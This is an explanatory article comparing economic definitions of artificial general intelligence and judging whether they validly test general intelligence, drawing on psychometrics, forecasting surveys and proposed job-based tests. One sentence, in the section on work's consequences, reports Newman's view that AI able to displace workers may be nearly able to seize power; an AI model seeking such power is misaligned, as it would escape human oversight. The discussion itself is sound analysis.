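# Economic Definitions of Artificial General Intelligence and Whether They Test General Intelligence

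## What is general intelligence, and what makes a test of it valid?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that has general intelligence at roughly human level. Most people who use the term accept this definition but disagree about how wide a range of abilities counts as general and which humans set the level. Economic definitions settle both points by reference to work. Depending on the definition, AGI exists once machines can do most of what people do for pay, replace workers, or earn money. The best-known example is in OpenAI's Charter, which sets the bar at outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work". Some proposed tests look only at whether an AI can make money on a crowd platform, a website where clients post paid tasks for anyone to take. Whether such criteria measure general intelligence depends on what general intelligence is and what makes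 a test valid.

### A disputed term

In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that in his personal view "we're there". Neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compares the model's results with many tests that researchers have proposed, and notes that the field has never generally accepted any of them.

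In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser traces the term "AGI" to a small group of researchers who kept talking about thinking machines in the 1990s, a low point for the field. They treated generality and level of intelligence as separate, so a system could be superhuman but narrow, like a pocket calculator, or general but barely articulate, like the first large language models. Later users conflated the two, and "AGI" now often means something well above human level. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google uses the older sense and holds that AGI arrived with language models. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, denies that today's systems are general, because a truly intelligent system would not have to read the whole internet first.

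More evidence about AI systems will not necessarily end this argument. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test a common claim against several families of definition. The claim was that AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It could be certified under a definition based on task performance, but not under definitions based on psychological profile or learning efficiency. The result under the economic definition was inconclusive for lack of evidence that machines were broadly replacing workers.

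### Tasks done and the ability behind them

Psychologists had the same trouble defining "intelligence". *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers about seventy definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. Several define intelligence by what a system accomplishes. Hassan Masum's is "doing well at a broad range of tasks", and Marvin Minsky's is "the ability to solve hard problems". Howard Gardner's comes closest to an economic criterion because it includes making products that a culture values. Other definitions concern what lets a system gain new abilities. Herbert Woodrow called intelligence "the capacity to acquire capacity", and Peter Voss wrote of "the ability to learn anything".

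The two kinds of wording can lead to different judgments of two systems with the same record. Suppose that each system completes ninety of a hundred office tasks, but engineers prepared one for every task separately, while the other worked out most of the tasks without preparation. Counting completed tasks would not distinguish the two systems, but testing both on a new task probably would. Hernández-Orallo, in *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, a chapter written for the OECD, argues for measuring AI by abilities because success at one task is a poor guide to what else a machine can do. Computers became superhuman at chess in the late 1990s but needed some twenty more years, and completely different methods, to reach human level at Go. One proposal for measuring the ability directly is skill-acquisition efficiency, or how little experience a system needs to become good at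 a new task, given what it already knows.

From their collection Legg and Hutter distilled a definition of their own: intelligence is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". It sounds like a count of tasks, but they regard learning and adaptation as implicit in it, because an agent without them would not get far in a wide range of environments. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned the sentence into a formula:

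Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward has a fixed upper limit. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes μ, so simple environments count more than complicated ones. No program can compute K in general, so a tester can only approximate the score.

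An economic definition has a similar structure, but it replaces the environments with occupations and weights them by wages or numbers of jobs. The weights can therefore change when wages do, even if no machine has changed. The list of occupations is also finite and public, so developers can prepare a system for the occupations on it, which they could not do for every computable environment.

### Three uses of an economic criterion

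People use economic criteria for AGI in three ways, and a criterion can suit one use and fail another. As a definition, it sets what "AGI" means. As a test, it treats doing paid work as evidence of general intelligence, which is something distinct from the work itself. As a forecasting marker, it picks out an event whose date is worth predicting, regardless of what that event shows about minds.

The psychologist Edwin Boring wrote that intelligence "is what is measured by intelligence tests", and someone could similarly define AGI as whatever does most paid work. Such a definition cannot be wrong in the way a test can. But if a system is AGI in this sense, it follows only that it does most paid work, not that it could cope with a problem nobody pays for. Most people who announce AGI seem to want the broader conclusion, so they need the criterion to work as a test of general intelligence.

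Aguilera Briones objects to the economic definition because economic value is not a cognitive property. A machine can displace a worker because it is cheap, and can match human thinking in areas where no labour market exists. But Aguilera Briones accepts that a criterion of this kind may be right for predicting effects on labour. A forecaster must still specify which event they are predicting. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is widely deployed and when it measurably changes society. They point out that a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour before 2045 may both be right.

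### What makes a test valid

In psychology, a "construct" is an attribute that a test is supposed to measure but that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or extraversion. Construct validity is the degree to which the test does measure that attribute. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) traces the idea to the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes construct validity as how far a score supports the claims people make about the attribute.

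David Wechsler thought that early intelligence tests relied too heavily on words. A deaf person, or someone taking the test in a second language, could be intelligent and still score badly. The score might accurately reflect that person's vocabulary, but it would be a bad measure of their intelligence. Legg and Hutter recount that Wechsler addressed this by mixing verbal and nonverbal problems and reporting a profile of scores alongside the total.

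To validate a test, researchers check whether its tasks cover all the important parts of the construct (content validity), whether its scores predict later performance (predictive validity), and whether its scores agree with other tests of the same thing and diverge from tests of different things (convergent and discriminant validity). AI researchers have done little of this. Bean and colleagues found that only 53.4% of 445 language model benchmarks came with any evidence of construct validity. Checking a new benchmark against an old one does not help much, because the old one may itself be invalid, as *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) points out.

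For a test with a pass mark, invalidity shows up as two kinds of error.

| | System has general intelligence | System lacks general intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes the test** | Correct pass | False pass: for example, a system that engineers prepared for each task separately |
| **Does not pass** | False fail: for example, an able system that the law bars from the work | Correct fail |

A test can pass a subject that lacks the ability being tested, or fail one that has it. The classic example of a false pass is Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from the people around it. Which error matters more depends on the test's purpose. Aguilera Briones notes that false alarms are acceptable in a rule meant to trigger precautions early, but not in a standard that settles publicly whether AGI has arrived.

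An economic test is sufficient for general intelligence if it has no false passes, meaning that only generally intelligent systems can pass it. A system without general intelligence could not pass through low price, narrow preparation, or hidden human help. *What is AGI?*, an older essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the obvious threat, a "Kludge AI" that combines many narrow programs, is superhuman at a few tasks, and cannot transfer what it has learned in one area to another. To be sufficient, the test would have to require a range of work that no such system could do.

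The test is necessary if it has no false fails, meaning that every generally intelligent system would pass it. MIRI's essay imagines a vocational exam for each economically important job and doubts that any single human could pass a long list of them. If that is right, a bar of "most jobs" would fail every individual human, even though humans are the standard example of general intelligence. The essay replies that an AGI, with near-perfect memory and no need for sleep, could train itself in all the required skills. That is reasonable, but it changes the criterion from what a system does to what it could learn to do.

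A test can be worth running even if passing it is neither sufficient nor necessary for general intelligence. By Bayes' rule, a pass multiplies the odds that a system has general intelligence by the pass rate among generally intelligent systems divided by the pass rate among all others. With hypothetical rates of 90% and 30%, this ratio is 3, so even odds become three to one. If developers then learn to prepare narrow systems for the test and raise the second rate to 80%, the ratio drops to about 1.1, and a pass is almost no evidence of general intelligence, even if the test stays the same.

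### Why a few tasks are enough for people

Testers can assess people on a small sample of tasks, rather than every task a job might involve, because people who do well on some tasks tend to do well on others. Charles Spearman noticed this pattern in children's school grades in different subjects, and according to *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable*, later researchers have found it across many cultures and populations. Full-scale IQ tests typically have 11 to 17 parts, covering things like memory, basic mathematics and spatial reasoning. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* reports that one common factor accounts for about half of the variance in people's scores on these tests. Psychologists call this the general factor, or *g*.

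In the simplest model, a person's score on a test is λ*g* + *e*, where λ is the weight of the general factor and *e* is whatever is peculiar to that test. If *g* accounts for half the variance of every test, λ is about 0.7 and any two tests correlate at about 0.5, so a single test is only a rough guide to another. When ten tests are added together, the peculiarities largely cancel. The total correlates with *g* at about 0.95, and with an eleventh test that the person has not yet taken at about 0.67. *What Can We Learn from “Not Much More than g”?* also describes positive correlations between cognitive tests and outside criteria, and treats job performance as one of the outcomes that general ability helps to explain. So when a person does several kinds of demanding work well, an observer can reasonably infer something about how well they would do other kinds.

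Psychologists still dispute what *g* is. Many see it as a single ability. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* reviews a rival account, the sampling model, in which test scores correlate only because any two tests draw on some of the same basic processes. Either way, the correlations are found across people, whose minds are all built in much the same way. Nothing about arithmetic or conversation itself requires that a system good at one be good at the other. Legg and Hutter give the example of the memory and calculation items in some intelligence tests, which people once considered hallmarks of intelligence but which are trivial for a computer.

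Psychometricians say a test has measurement invariance when its items measure the same thing in one group as in another. Researchers check for this by fitting the same statistical model to both groups' answers and comparing the parameters. *Position* (2025), which argues against giving AI systems human tests, did this with a personality questionnaire and found that invariance did not hold between humans and language models. Hernández-Orallo expects the same of ability tests, because traits that are correlated in humans may not be correlated in machines, and cites programs that excelled at IQ test problems but could do nothing else.

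Those programs are older than today's large models, each of which handles many tasks. Current models' scores do correlate strongly across benchmarks, at 0.79 on average over the twelve examined in *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026). But correlation among machines is weaker evidence of general intelligence than it looks. MIRI points out in its essay that even the Kludge AI would probably show it, since more hardware would improve many of its narrow programs at once.

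Without a general factor, a tester can still generalise by drawing tasks at random from a defined population, as a pollster does with people. Testing a system on a hundred randomly drawn paid tasks would estimate the share of all paid tasks it can do to within about ten percentage points. Bean and colleagues found random sampling in only 17.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed. The estimate would apply only to paid tasks, and extending it to unpaid or unfamiliar ones would require a separate argument.

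## Which definitions tie AGI to human jobs?

To estimate what share of paid work a machine can do, a tester must first decide what counts as paid work and what counts as doing it. Since 2005 several researchers and companies have tied AGI to human jobs, and they have settled these points differently or left them open. Most of the differences come down to five settings:

- which tasks count, for example all paid work or only work at a computer
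- how the tester weights them: every occupation equally, by number of workers, or by wages
- the comparison class, meaning the humans whom the machine must match or beat
- how much human help the machine may have, and how much it may cost
- whether the machine only has to be able to do the work, or must actually have replaced people

### The employment test

Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, proposed the "employment test" in his 2005 *AI Magazine* article "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!" He wanted it to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in a typed conversation. To pass Nilsson's test, AI programs would have to be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. Researchers could track progress by "the fraction of these jobs that can be acceptably performed by machines". Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* reproduces the passage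 with Nilsson's sample of 22 job titles, which include dishwasher, roofer's helper, paralegal, geographer, and marriage and family counsellor. The sample came from America's Job Bank, which listed more than 1,500 jobs according to his 2008 lecture slides, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*.

Nilsson expected some colleagues to object that nobody would ever automate all of those jobs. He answered by asking what they thought human-level AI meant, since "humans do all of those things". No one person does all of them, so the machine is in effect compared with the whole workforce, and each job's own workers set the standard for that job. The machine has to do the job acceptably but need not do it better than people.

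The fraction of jobs automated is simple to calculate but weights occupations oddly. If each job title on the list counts once, automating the work of geographers raises the score as much as automating the work of retail salespeople, who are far more numerous.

As MIRI recounts, Nilsson wrote later in the article that machines would not have to take the jobs; it would be enough to test whether "we have the capability to automate them". Part of his reason was that many of today's jobs will probably disappear anyway, as buggy-whip manufacturing did. Because jobs disappear, a tester also has to fix the list of jobs at some date. Otherwise, if machines took over 500 of the 1,500 jobs and those jobs dropped off the list, the machines would get no credit for them. Nilsson (2010), in *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence*, restated the criterion as knowing how to build machines that "can do what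 we now pay humans to do". He included unskilled, skilled, managerial and office work, and set no limit on what the machines could cost.

### Most work, or all of it

OpenAI defines AGI in its Charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) reported on the new Charter in April of that year. The definition is stricter than Nilsson's in one way, because the systems must outperform humans rather than do an acceptable job. It also replaces Nilsson's sliding scale with a threshold, "most" economically valuable work.

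The Charter gives no way to tell when a system has crossed that threshold. "Most" could refer to occupations, hours worked or wages. Physical work seems to count, since much of it is economically valuable, and unpaid work such as looking after one's own children may count too. "Highly autonomous" implies a limit on human help, but the Charter doesn't specify that limit, and OpenAI doesn't mention price. The definition seems to concern ability, because a system could outperform workers in a trial before any employer used it.

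The word "humans" is also ambiguous. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) points out that it could mean the best human at each task, a person picked at random, or an average of all humanity. The paper finds the same problem in Google's definition, AI that is "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks", and in Microsoft's description of AGI as the point at which an AI can match humans at all tasks. Both definitions require only parity, and Google's leaves out physical work.

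OpenAI has not kept to one definition. Its page *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans" and does not mention work. A set of narrow machines that together did most jobs better than people might meet the Charter's definition but not this one. Leaked documents that Fletcher and Khan cite contain another criterion, $100 billion in profits. In 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published new principles for the company, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) summed up as "Less AGI, more power question".

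Surveys of AI experts have used stricter wording. In 2016 Katja Grace and her collaborators asked machine learning researchers when "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) would exist, defined as when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" (as quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum's article *Artificial intelligence*). Because the definition covers every task, a tester doesn't have to decide how much weight to give each one. "Unaided" rules out human help, and "more cheaply" limits cost. Grace and her collaborators also told respondents to think about feasibility rather than adoption, and to ignore aspects of a task in which being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

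Grace and her collaborators also asked about "full automation of labor", the point at which unaided machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents expected this to come decades after HLMI, even though occupations are made up of tasks and machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. This suggests that experts' answers depend heavily on whether the question is about tasks or jobs.

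Both would give many false fails if used as definitions of AGI. A machine that surpassed people at everything except repairing small engines would not count as HLMI, and neither would any human. AI Impacts (2014), a project that studies AI forecasting, noted that a machine at least as good as a human at every mental skill would in practice be much better at many of them, and so might seem "very super-human" rather than human-level. The cost condition can also cause false fails, because a machine with all of a human worker's abilities would not qualify if it were too expensive to run. AI Impacts considers it hard to infer how long it would take to go from human-level AI at any price to AI that might replace a human, even if hardware keeps getting cheaper.

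### Hiring decisions and hidden tasks

Two more recent proposals describe a test procedure. One is the "economic Turing test", which Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, explained in a podcast interview in July 2025. An employer contracts an agent to do a particular job for one or three months. If the employer then decides to hire the agent, and it turns out to be a machine, the machine has passed the test for that job. To extend the test to the whole economy, Mann suggested using a basket of jobs, like the basket of goods that statisticians use to measure inflation. His threshold was "50% of money-weighted jobs", though he said the exact figure did not matter much. In the interview transcript, *Anthropic’s Benjamin Mann* (2025), he says that he did not invent the test.

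Mann did not offer it as a test of general intelligence either. He said he no longer used the term "AGI" much and preferred "transformative AI", which is about whether AI is transforming society and the economy, rather than whether it can do everything people do. In the terms used earlier, his test is a forecasting marker. But Lenny's Newsletter advertised it on the podcast's page, *Anthropic co-founder on quitting OpenAI, AGI predictions, $100M talent wars, 20% unemployment*, as a test "for knowing when we've achieved AGI".

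Mann's test compares the agent with whoever else the employer could have hired. Employers would presumably consider the agent's price, but Mann did not say what it should be. The employer does not know that the agent is a machine, which prevents prejudice against machines but makes the test hard to apply to work done in person. As worded, the test could fail machines at manual jobs they do well, since even an excellent dishwashing robot might obviously be a robot. Mann expected a machine to pass before most of the economic effects appeared, because institutions change slowly. The test therefore measures ability rather than the replacement of workers across the economy.

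Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and educator, proposed the "Turing-AGI Test" in January 2026. The test subject, either a machine or a skilled professional, uses a computer with internet access, a web browser and video-call software. A judge designs several days of work for the subject. In Ng's example, the subject trains as a call centre operator and then takes calls, receiving feedback throughout. A machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human, and it does not have to pretend to be human. Ng (2026), in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, recalls that programs in the Loebner Prize, a competition based on the original Turing test, had to imitate human typing errors to fool the judges.

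Ng's test differs from the others mainly in that the subject does not know in advance what the work will be. Ng argues that when a benchmark's questions are fixed, AI teams tune their models to them, at least indirectly. This is harder when a judge can choose any work. But a single trial might cover only one job, and the result could depend on which job the judge picked. Sampling many jobs at random would solve this, but a hundred three-day trials would take 300 days unless several judges worked in parallel.

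Ng argues that if computers are as intelligent as humans, they should be able to do work as well as a person someone might hire. If he is right, a system must be able to pass the test to count as AGI. Whether passing is also enough depends on how well the hidden tasks prevent developers from preparing a system narrowly for the test.

The table compares the six criteria.

| | Tasks | Weights | Comparison class | Help and cost | Ability or replacement |
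|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment test (2005) | Paid jobs of all kinds | Apparently each job title equally | Acceptable work in each job | No limit on cost | Ability |
| OpenAI Charter (2018) | "Economically valuable work" | Not stated | "Humans" | "Highly autonomous"; no limit on cost | Apparently ability |
| HLMI (2016 survey) | Every task | Not needed | Human workers | No help; cheaper than workers | Ability |
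| Full automation of labour (2016 survey) | Every occupation | Not needed | Human workers | No help; cheaper than workers | Ability |
| Economic Turing test (2025) | A basket of jobs | By money | Others the employer could hire | Price left to the employer | Ability, shown by a decision to hire |
| Turing-AGI Test (2026) | Remote work chosen by a judge | Judge's choice | A skilled professional | Training and feedback allowed; no limit on cost | Ability |

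None of the six definitions requires machines to have replaced workers on a large scale, so people who use employment statistics to decide whether AGI has arrived are applying a different criterion.

### One system, several verdicts

A hypothetical economy of 100 workers in five occupations shows how much the settings matter. In it, an AI system called Ledger can do everything that software developers and accountants do, and nothing else.

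| Occupation | Workers | Wage per worker | Total wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software developer | 10 | $150,000 | $1.5 million |
| Accountant | 15 | $100,000 | $1.5 million |
| Paralegal | 5 | $60,000 | $0.3 million |
| Shop assistant | 40 | $30,000 | $1.2 million |
| Home care worker | 30 | $30,000 | $0.9 million |

Suppose a system is AGI if it can do more than half of all paid work, weighted by wages, at least as well as the average worker, regardless of cost. Ledger can do work that accounts for $3 million of the $5.4 million in total wages, or 56%, so it is AGI under this definition.

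Changing one setting at a time gives different results. If the tester weights occupations by number of workers, Ledger's share falls to 25%, and if every occupation counts equally, it is 40%, so Ledger fails either way. If unpaid care at home also counts, and is worth $1 million, the share is 47% and Ledger narrowly fails. If Ledger has to beat the best workers rather than the average, and the best developers are still better than Ledger, only accounting counts and the share is 28%. If Ledger has to be cheaper than the people it would replace, and costs $120,000 a year for each worker's output, only software development counts, because developers earn more than that and accountants earn less. The share is again 28%. If only actual replacement counts, and firms have so far replaced a tenth of their developers and accountants, the share is about 6%.

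A change of setting can also increase the share of work Ledger can do, even though the system stays the same. Weighted by workers, Ledger can do only 25% of all the work, but 83% of the work in the three office occupations. Depending on which occupations are counted, it could be truthful for a company to announce that a system like Ledger does most work, or for a critic to reply that the system does a quarter.

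### One teachable system or many special ones

The verdict on Ledger is also the same whether it is one system that learned two professions or two programs that share a name. Nilsson considered this difference important. A "Kludge AI" made of 750 narrow programs could reach 50% on a list of 1,500 jobs.

*Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) reprints the summary of Nilsson's 2005 article, in which he claims that real human-level AI would imply that machines could do most of the tasks people perform for pay. He does not claim the converse, that such machines would have human-level intelligence. Instead of building special-purpose systems to reach this level of automation, he wanted researchers to develop "general-purpose, educable systems" that could learn, or be taught, any of the thousands of jobs people can do. These systems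 would start with a limited but extensive set of built-in abilities, including the ability to improve through learning.

Nilsson had held this view for some time. In 1995 he called for "habile" systems, which would learn to use specialised software tools as people do. The next year he challenged AI researchers to build a robot that could run errands in an ordinary office building, a challenge he repeats in his 2010 book. The robot would have to do, or learn from instruction to do, any task that people could reasonably expect of a machine with its sensors and limbs, and work for a year without returning to the factory for reprogramming. Nilsson thought people in the building would ask for things that its programmers had not anticipated.

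Nilsson saw STAIR, a robot at Stanford University, as one project working towards this challenge. Its developers trained it on thousands of labelled pictures of objects such as staplers and coffee mugs, then gave it objects it had not seen before, including keys and rolls of duct tape. It picked them up 87.8% of the time. This is a limited kind of generality because only the objects were new, and his challenge also required new tasks.

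There was little commercial demand for such machines. When Nilsson proposed general-purpose robots in the 1970s and 1980s, potential sponsors asked what exactly the robot would do, and the answer "general purpose" seldom satisfied those with a specific problem to solve. A buyer who needs one job done has no particular reason to pay for a machine that could learn others.

Adams and colleagues adopted Nilsson's goal for AGI research and made teachability an explicit requirement. A system must be able to take on new tasks without anyone reprogramming it, though it may change its own structure as it develops. Their example is Watson, the IBM system that beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Moving Watson to insurance or call centre work would have required engineers to reprogram much of it and people to score relevant data. They compare this to performing brain surgery on a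 person before each new kind of task.

Nilsson's score was a fraction of jobs and did not include teachability, which may be why later definitions easily dropped it. An encyclopedia article, *Artificial general intelligence*, as it stood in 2024, reduces his test to a machine doing "an economically important job" at least as well as humans in that job, so a program that could only do bookkeeping would pass. The Charter refers to "systems" and the survey definitions to "machines", so a large collection of specialised machines could satisfy either. Mann's basket counts the jobs an agent can do, regardless of how it gained the ability. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) lists several meanings of "generality" that researchers tend to conflate, including the capability to be trained for any task and the ability to perform many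 predefined tasks. Nilsson wanted the capability to be trained, but his score and most later economic definitions count predefined tasks.

Ng's test comes closest to restoring Nilsson's condition, because it can include a training period and the developers do not know which job they are preparing for. But Ng asks only whether the machine ends up working as well as a skilled human, so a system that already knew call centre work from its original training would pass just as easily as one that learned the job during the test. To tell them apart, the judge would have to record how much instruction each needed on unfamiliar work.

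## What speaks for defining AGI by economic work?

Under most economic definitions, it doesn't matter how a machine became able to do a job, and supporters have several reasons for accepting this. Some concern what people need to know about AI, and others how hard it is to fake paid work. Only the argument from the variety of the economy is meant to show that a machine would need general intelligence to do most paid work.

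### Work has consequences

People who ask when AGI will arrive mostly want to know how AI will affect society. Much of that effect will come from machines doing work that people are now paid to do. If a definition should pick out what people need to know about, "AGI" should mean AI that can do this work.

In *Beyond the Turing Test*, Steve Newman (2023) proposes judging AI by how far it can displace people at work, because automating a job lowers costs and forces people to find other work. He argues that once software starts displacing workers, companies also have a huge incentive to build more capable AI. He adds that AI able to displace workers may be nearly sophisticated enough to seize power, so displacement is a useful warning sign.

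Benjamin Mann gives a similar reason for his economic Turing test. He expects massive effects on GDP and employment if machines pass it at his threshold. In *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman (2023) proposed giving an AI $100,000 and telling it to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. He thought success would show that AI could take over large parts of business with little supervision.

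This argument supports using economic work as a forecasting marker, which is how Mann and Suleyman use it. Suleyman expects AI to pass his test long before AGI exists. To show that economic work is a valid test of intelligence, supporters would need a further premise, that only a generally intelligent technology could have such large economic effects. But shipping containers put many dockworkers out of work, and they are not intelligent. Supporters can reply that AI is different because it replaces thinking, but they still have to assume that employers choose machines for their abilities and not mainly for their price.

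### Clients have a reason to reject bad work

Payment for work should be better evidence of ability than a benchmark score, because a client who pays for bad work loses money and so has a reason to check it. Most clients also have no stake in whether anyone calls the worker AGI. A benchmark's designer chooses both the questions and the marking scheme, and loses little if a useless system scores well.

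Aguilera Briones gives a reason to want outside judges, though without endorsing the economic definition. A criterion from a company that profits from the verdict may be correct, but it is no more independent than a safety standard written by the firm it regulates. Newman thinks the job market provides that independence. He defines human-level performance on a task as the level at which employers would stop employing humans to do it, and argues that nobody can fake this with a clever demo.

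In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel (2025), a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, judges the capability of AI models by how much the whole market spends on them. He notes that knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year. If AI models were as capable as these workers, he argues, companies would spend trillions on them, and in December 2025 companies were spending far less. He rejects the explanation that new technology takes time to spread, because an AI worker could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes. Hiring a person is also risky because employers can't easily tell who is good, while a company could start another copy of a model it had already vetted.

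Newman is less confident that the market reacts so quickly. An employer may keep paying people for a task that a computer does just as well, because the task is part of a larger job, because the employer distrusts an unfamiliar mix of strengths and weaknesses, or because the law requires a licensed person. He concludes that computers would displace workers well after becoming able to do their work. If he is right, low spending on AI is only weak evidence that the models lack ability. It would be stronger evidence in occupations with few legal barriers, where a company can try a model cheaply.

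Clients' judgments support using paid work as a test, but mainly of the work they bought. A client who is happy with a translation has no reason to find out whether the translator can also keep accounts. To infer general intelligence from payment, a tester would have to collect such judgments across many kinds of work, rule out hidden human help, and assume that clients pay because the work is good. Newman concedes in a footnote that AI could displace some workers by being fast and cheap before it matches their ability. He guesses that this will be uncommon because "quick, cheap, crappy work" wins in relatively few jobs.

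### The economy is too varied to prepare for

One argument for defining AGI by economic work starts from the vast number of tasks in the economy, which keep changing. Preparing a machine for each task separately would be too slow and expensive, so a machine that could do most paid work would have to learn new tasks for itself. The ability to learn many kinds of new tasks is a large part of what people mean by general intelligence.

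Counts of occupations and skills support the first premise. Hernández-Orallo cites ESCO, a classification of work that covers about 3,000 occupations and 13,500 skills. He also expects tasks to change faster as AI spreads, since people will take on new work such as setting goals for AI systems, monitoring them and preparing their training material. He argues that to have an economic advantage over human labour, AI "needs general abilities rather than specialised skills", so that it can adapt to new tasks and procedures faster than people do.

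Patel thinks even a single job is too varied to train a model for each task. He describes a dinner where a biologist said her work included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that a model could easily be trained to do that. Patel agrees, but points out that the next lab prepares its slides differently and has other small tasks. For example, a model that cost $20,000 to train on one lab's slides and saved $5,000 of a biologist's time each year would pay for itself only if the lab kept preparing slides the same way for four years. A person can learn the task from a colleague's explanation, and Patel thinks this is why human workers are valuable.

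Adams and colleagues based their requirements for AGI tests on similar features. They wanted tasks to be "complex, diverse and novel" and the environment to be open, so that a machine could not rely on a fixed library of objects and events. They expected these conditions to exclude most narrow systems but did not claim that the conditions were sufficient. Real workplaces meet these conditions without anyone having to design a test.

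If the argument is sound, a test covering most of the economy would greatly reduce false passes. Suppose that 90% of generally intelligent systems would pass such a test, but only 3% of other systems would. A pass would then multiply the odds that a system has general intelligence by 30. This is much stronger support for economic work as a test than the other arguments provide.

But "most of the economy" has to mean many kinds of work, because Ledger, the imaginary system that could do only software development and accounting, did 56% of all work by wages. The argument also does not support a test consisting of one job or one sum of money. And Hernández-Orallo himself prefers to test abilities directly, so he does not conclude from the argument that testers should use jobs.

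The premise that most needs defending is that developers cannot prepare a system for most of the economy in advance. A single large training effort might cover thousands of tasks. Patel reports that AI companies already pay for practice environments in which models learn to use web browsers or build financial models in Excel. He takes this as a sign that the models cannot yet learn these skills on the job.

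### The drop-in remote worker

One popular economic standard requires AI to learn on the job. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that chatbots would develop into a "drop-in remote worker", an agent that joins a company, is onboarded like a new employee, messages colleagues and uses the company's software. Given a big project, it would complete the equivalent of several weeks of human work on its own. He expected such systems by 2027 and called them AGI because they could automate basically all jobs that people can do remotely.

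He thought that the models of 2024 lacked three things:

- **Context.** GPT-4 was like a smart new hire who had arrived five minutes earlier and had not read any of the company's documents.
- **Time to think.** If a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute (a token is a word or part of one), the few hundred tokens over which GPT-4 could reason coherently amount to a few minutes of thought. Millions of tokens would amount to months of full-time work.
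- **Use of a computer.** The worker would have to join video calls, search the web and use ordinary applications as a person does.

The standard leaves out manual work, and Aschenbrenner accepted that robotics might take longer. It limits human help to roughly what a new employee gets. It also partly restores the teachability that Nilsson wanted, because the worker has to learn a company's private documents, habits and current projects on the job, since they are not in a model's training data.

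How much this shows about general intelligence depends on how many kinds of jobs the worker can take. An agent that could join any accounting firm would have to learn each firm's procedures, but it might know nothing except accounting. Aschenbrenner's wording covers both a single job ("my or my friends' job") and all remote jobs, but only the ability to do all remote jobs is a demanding test of generality.

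Forecasters have adopted the standard for judging when AGI has arrived. Manifold, a website where people bet on future events, hosts a market on the year AI will reach "truly human-level intelligence -- mentally, not physically". The market's author noted that chess, explaining jokes and hard mathematics problems had all once seemed to require AGI, and chose the drop-in remote worker as best capturing the spirit of the term. The market does not require mass unemployment, because its author wanted to allow for AGI arriving without drastically changing the world.

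The author asked people not to trade until the rules were clearer. A machine that is slower and more expensive than a human does not count, but one that is slower and much cheaper might. The author suggested asking whether employers hiring for remote jobs generally prefer AI, and whether the comparison should be with a median college-educated native speaker from a rich country. These rules make the event easier to recognise, but they bring price into a question about intelligence.

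### Results can settle what "understanding" cannot

One reason to define AGI by economic work is that people can usually agree more easily on whether a machine has finished a job than on whether it understands anything. Aguilera Briones gives the example of researchers who claimed in 2023 to see "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. Their critics largely accepted what the model had done but disputed whether it amounted to general intelligence. This argument assumes that a public criterion should depend on things people can check.

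Alan Turing did something similar in 1950, when he replaced the question of whether machines can think with an imitation game. In his lecture slides, Nilsson presented the employment test alongside Turing's as a way to tell whether a computer was intelligent. Suleyman wrote that his own test was about what a machine can do, not whether it is "intelligent as such". The roboticist Rodney Brooks found it "murky" what an agent must be able to do to count as generally intelligent. To make the question concrete, he chose two applications in which agents would do real work, and required them to do it as well as one could expect of a person.

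This argument supports defining AGI by economic work, because it is reasonable to replace a disputed idea with something people can check. However, it supports other checkable results, such as exam marks, just as much. For the definition to be a valid test, supporters would have to show that a machine's results in the jobs tested predict its results elsewhere.

Newman doubts that short tests can do this. He quotes Brooks's warning that an AI program's competence may be extraordinarily narrow, unlike any person's. He therefore recommends trial projects that would take a skilled person hours, days or longer, and that depend on knowledge an employee would build up over time. He also doesn't look for a single verdict, because in his view GPT-4 was both above and below human level. It beat 90% of people who take the bar exam but could not follow a simple variation on a well-known river-crossing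 puzzle. His approach would produce a growing list of jobs that machines can hold down, with no specific date for AGI's arrival.

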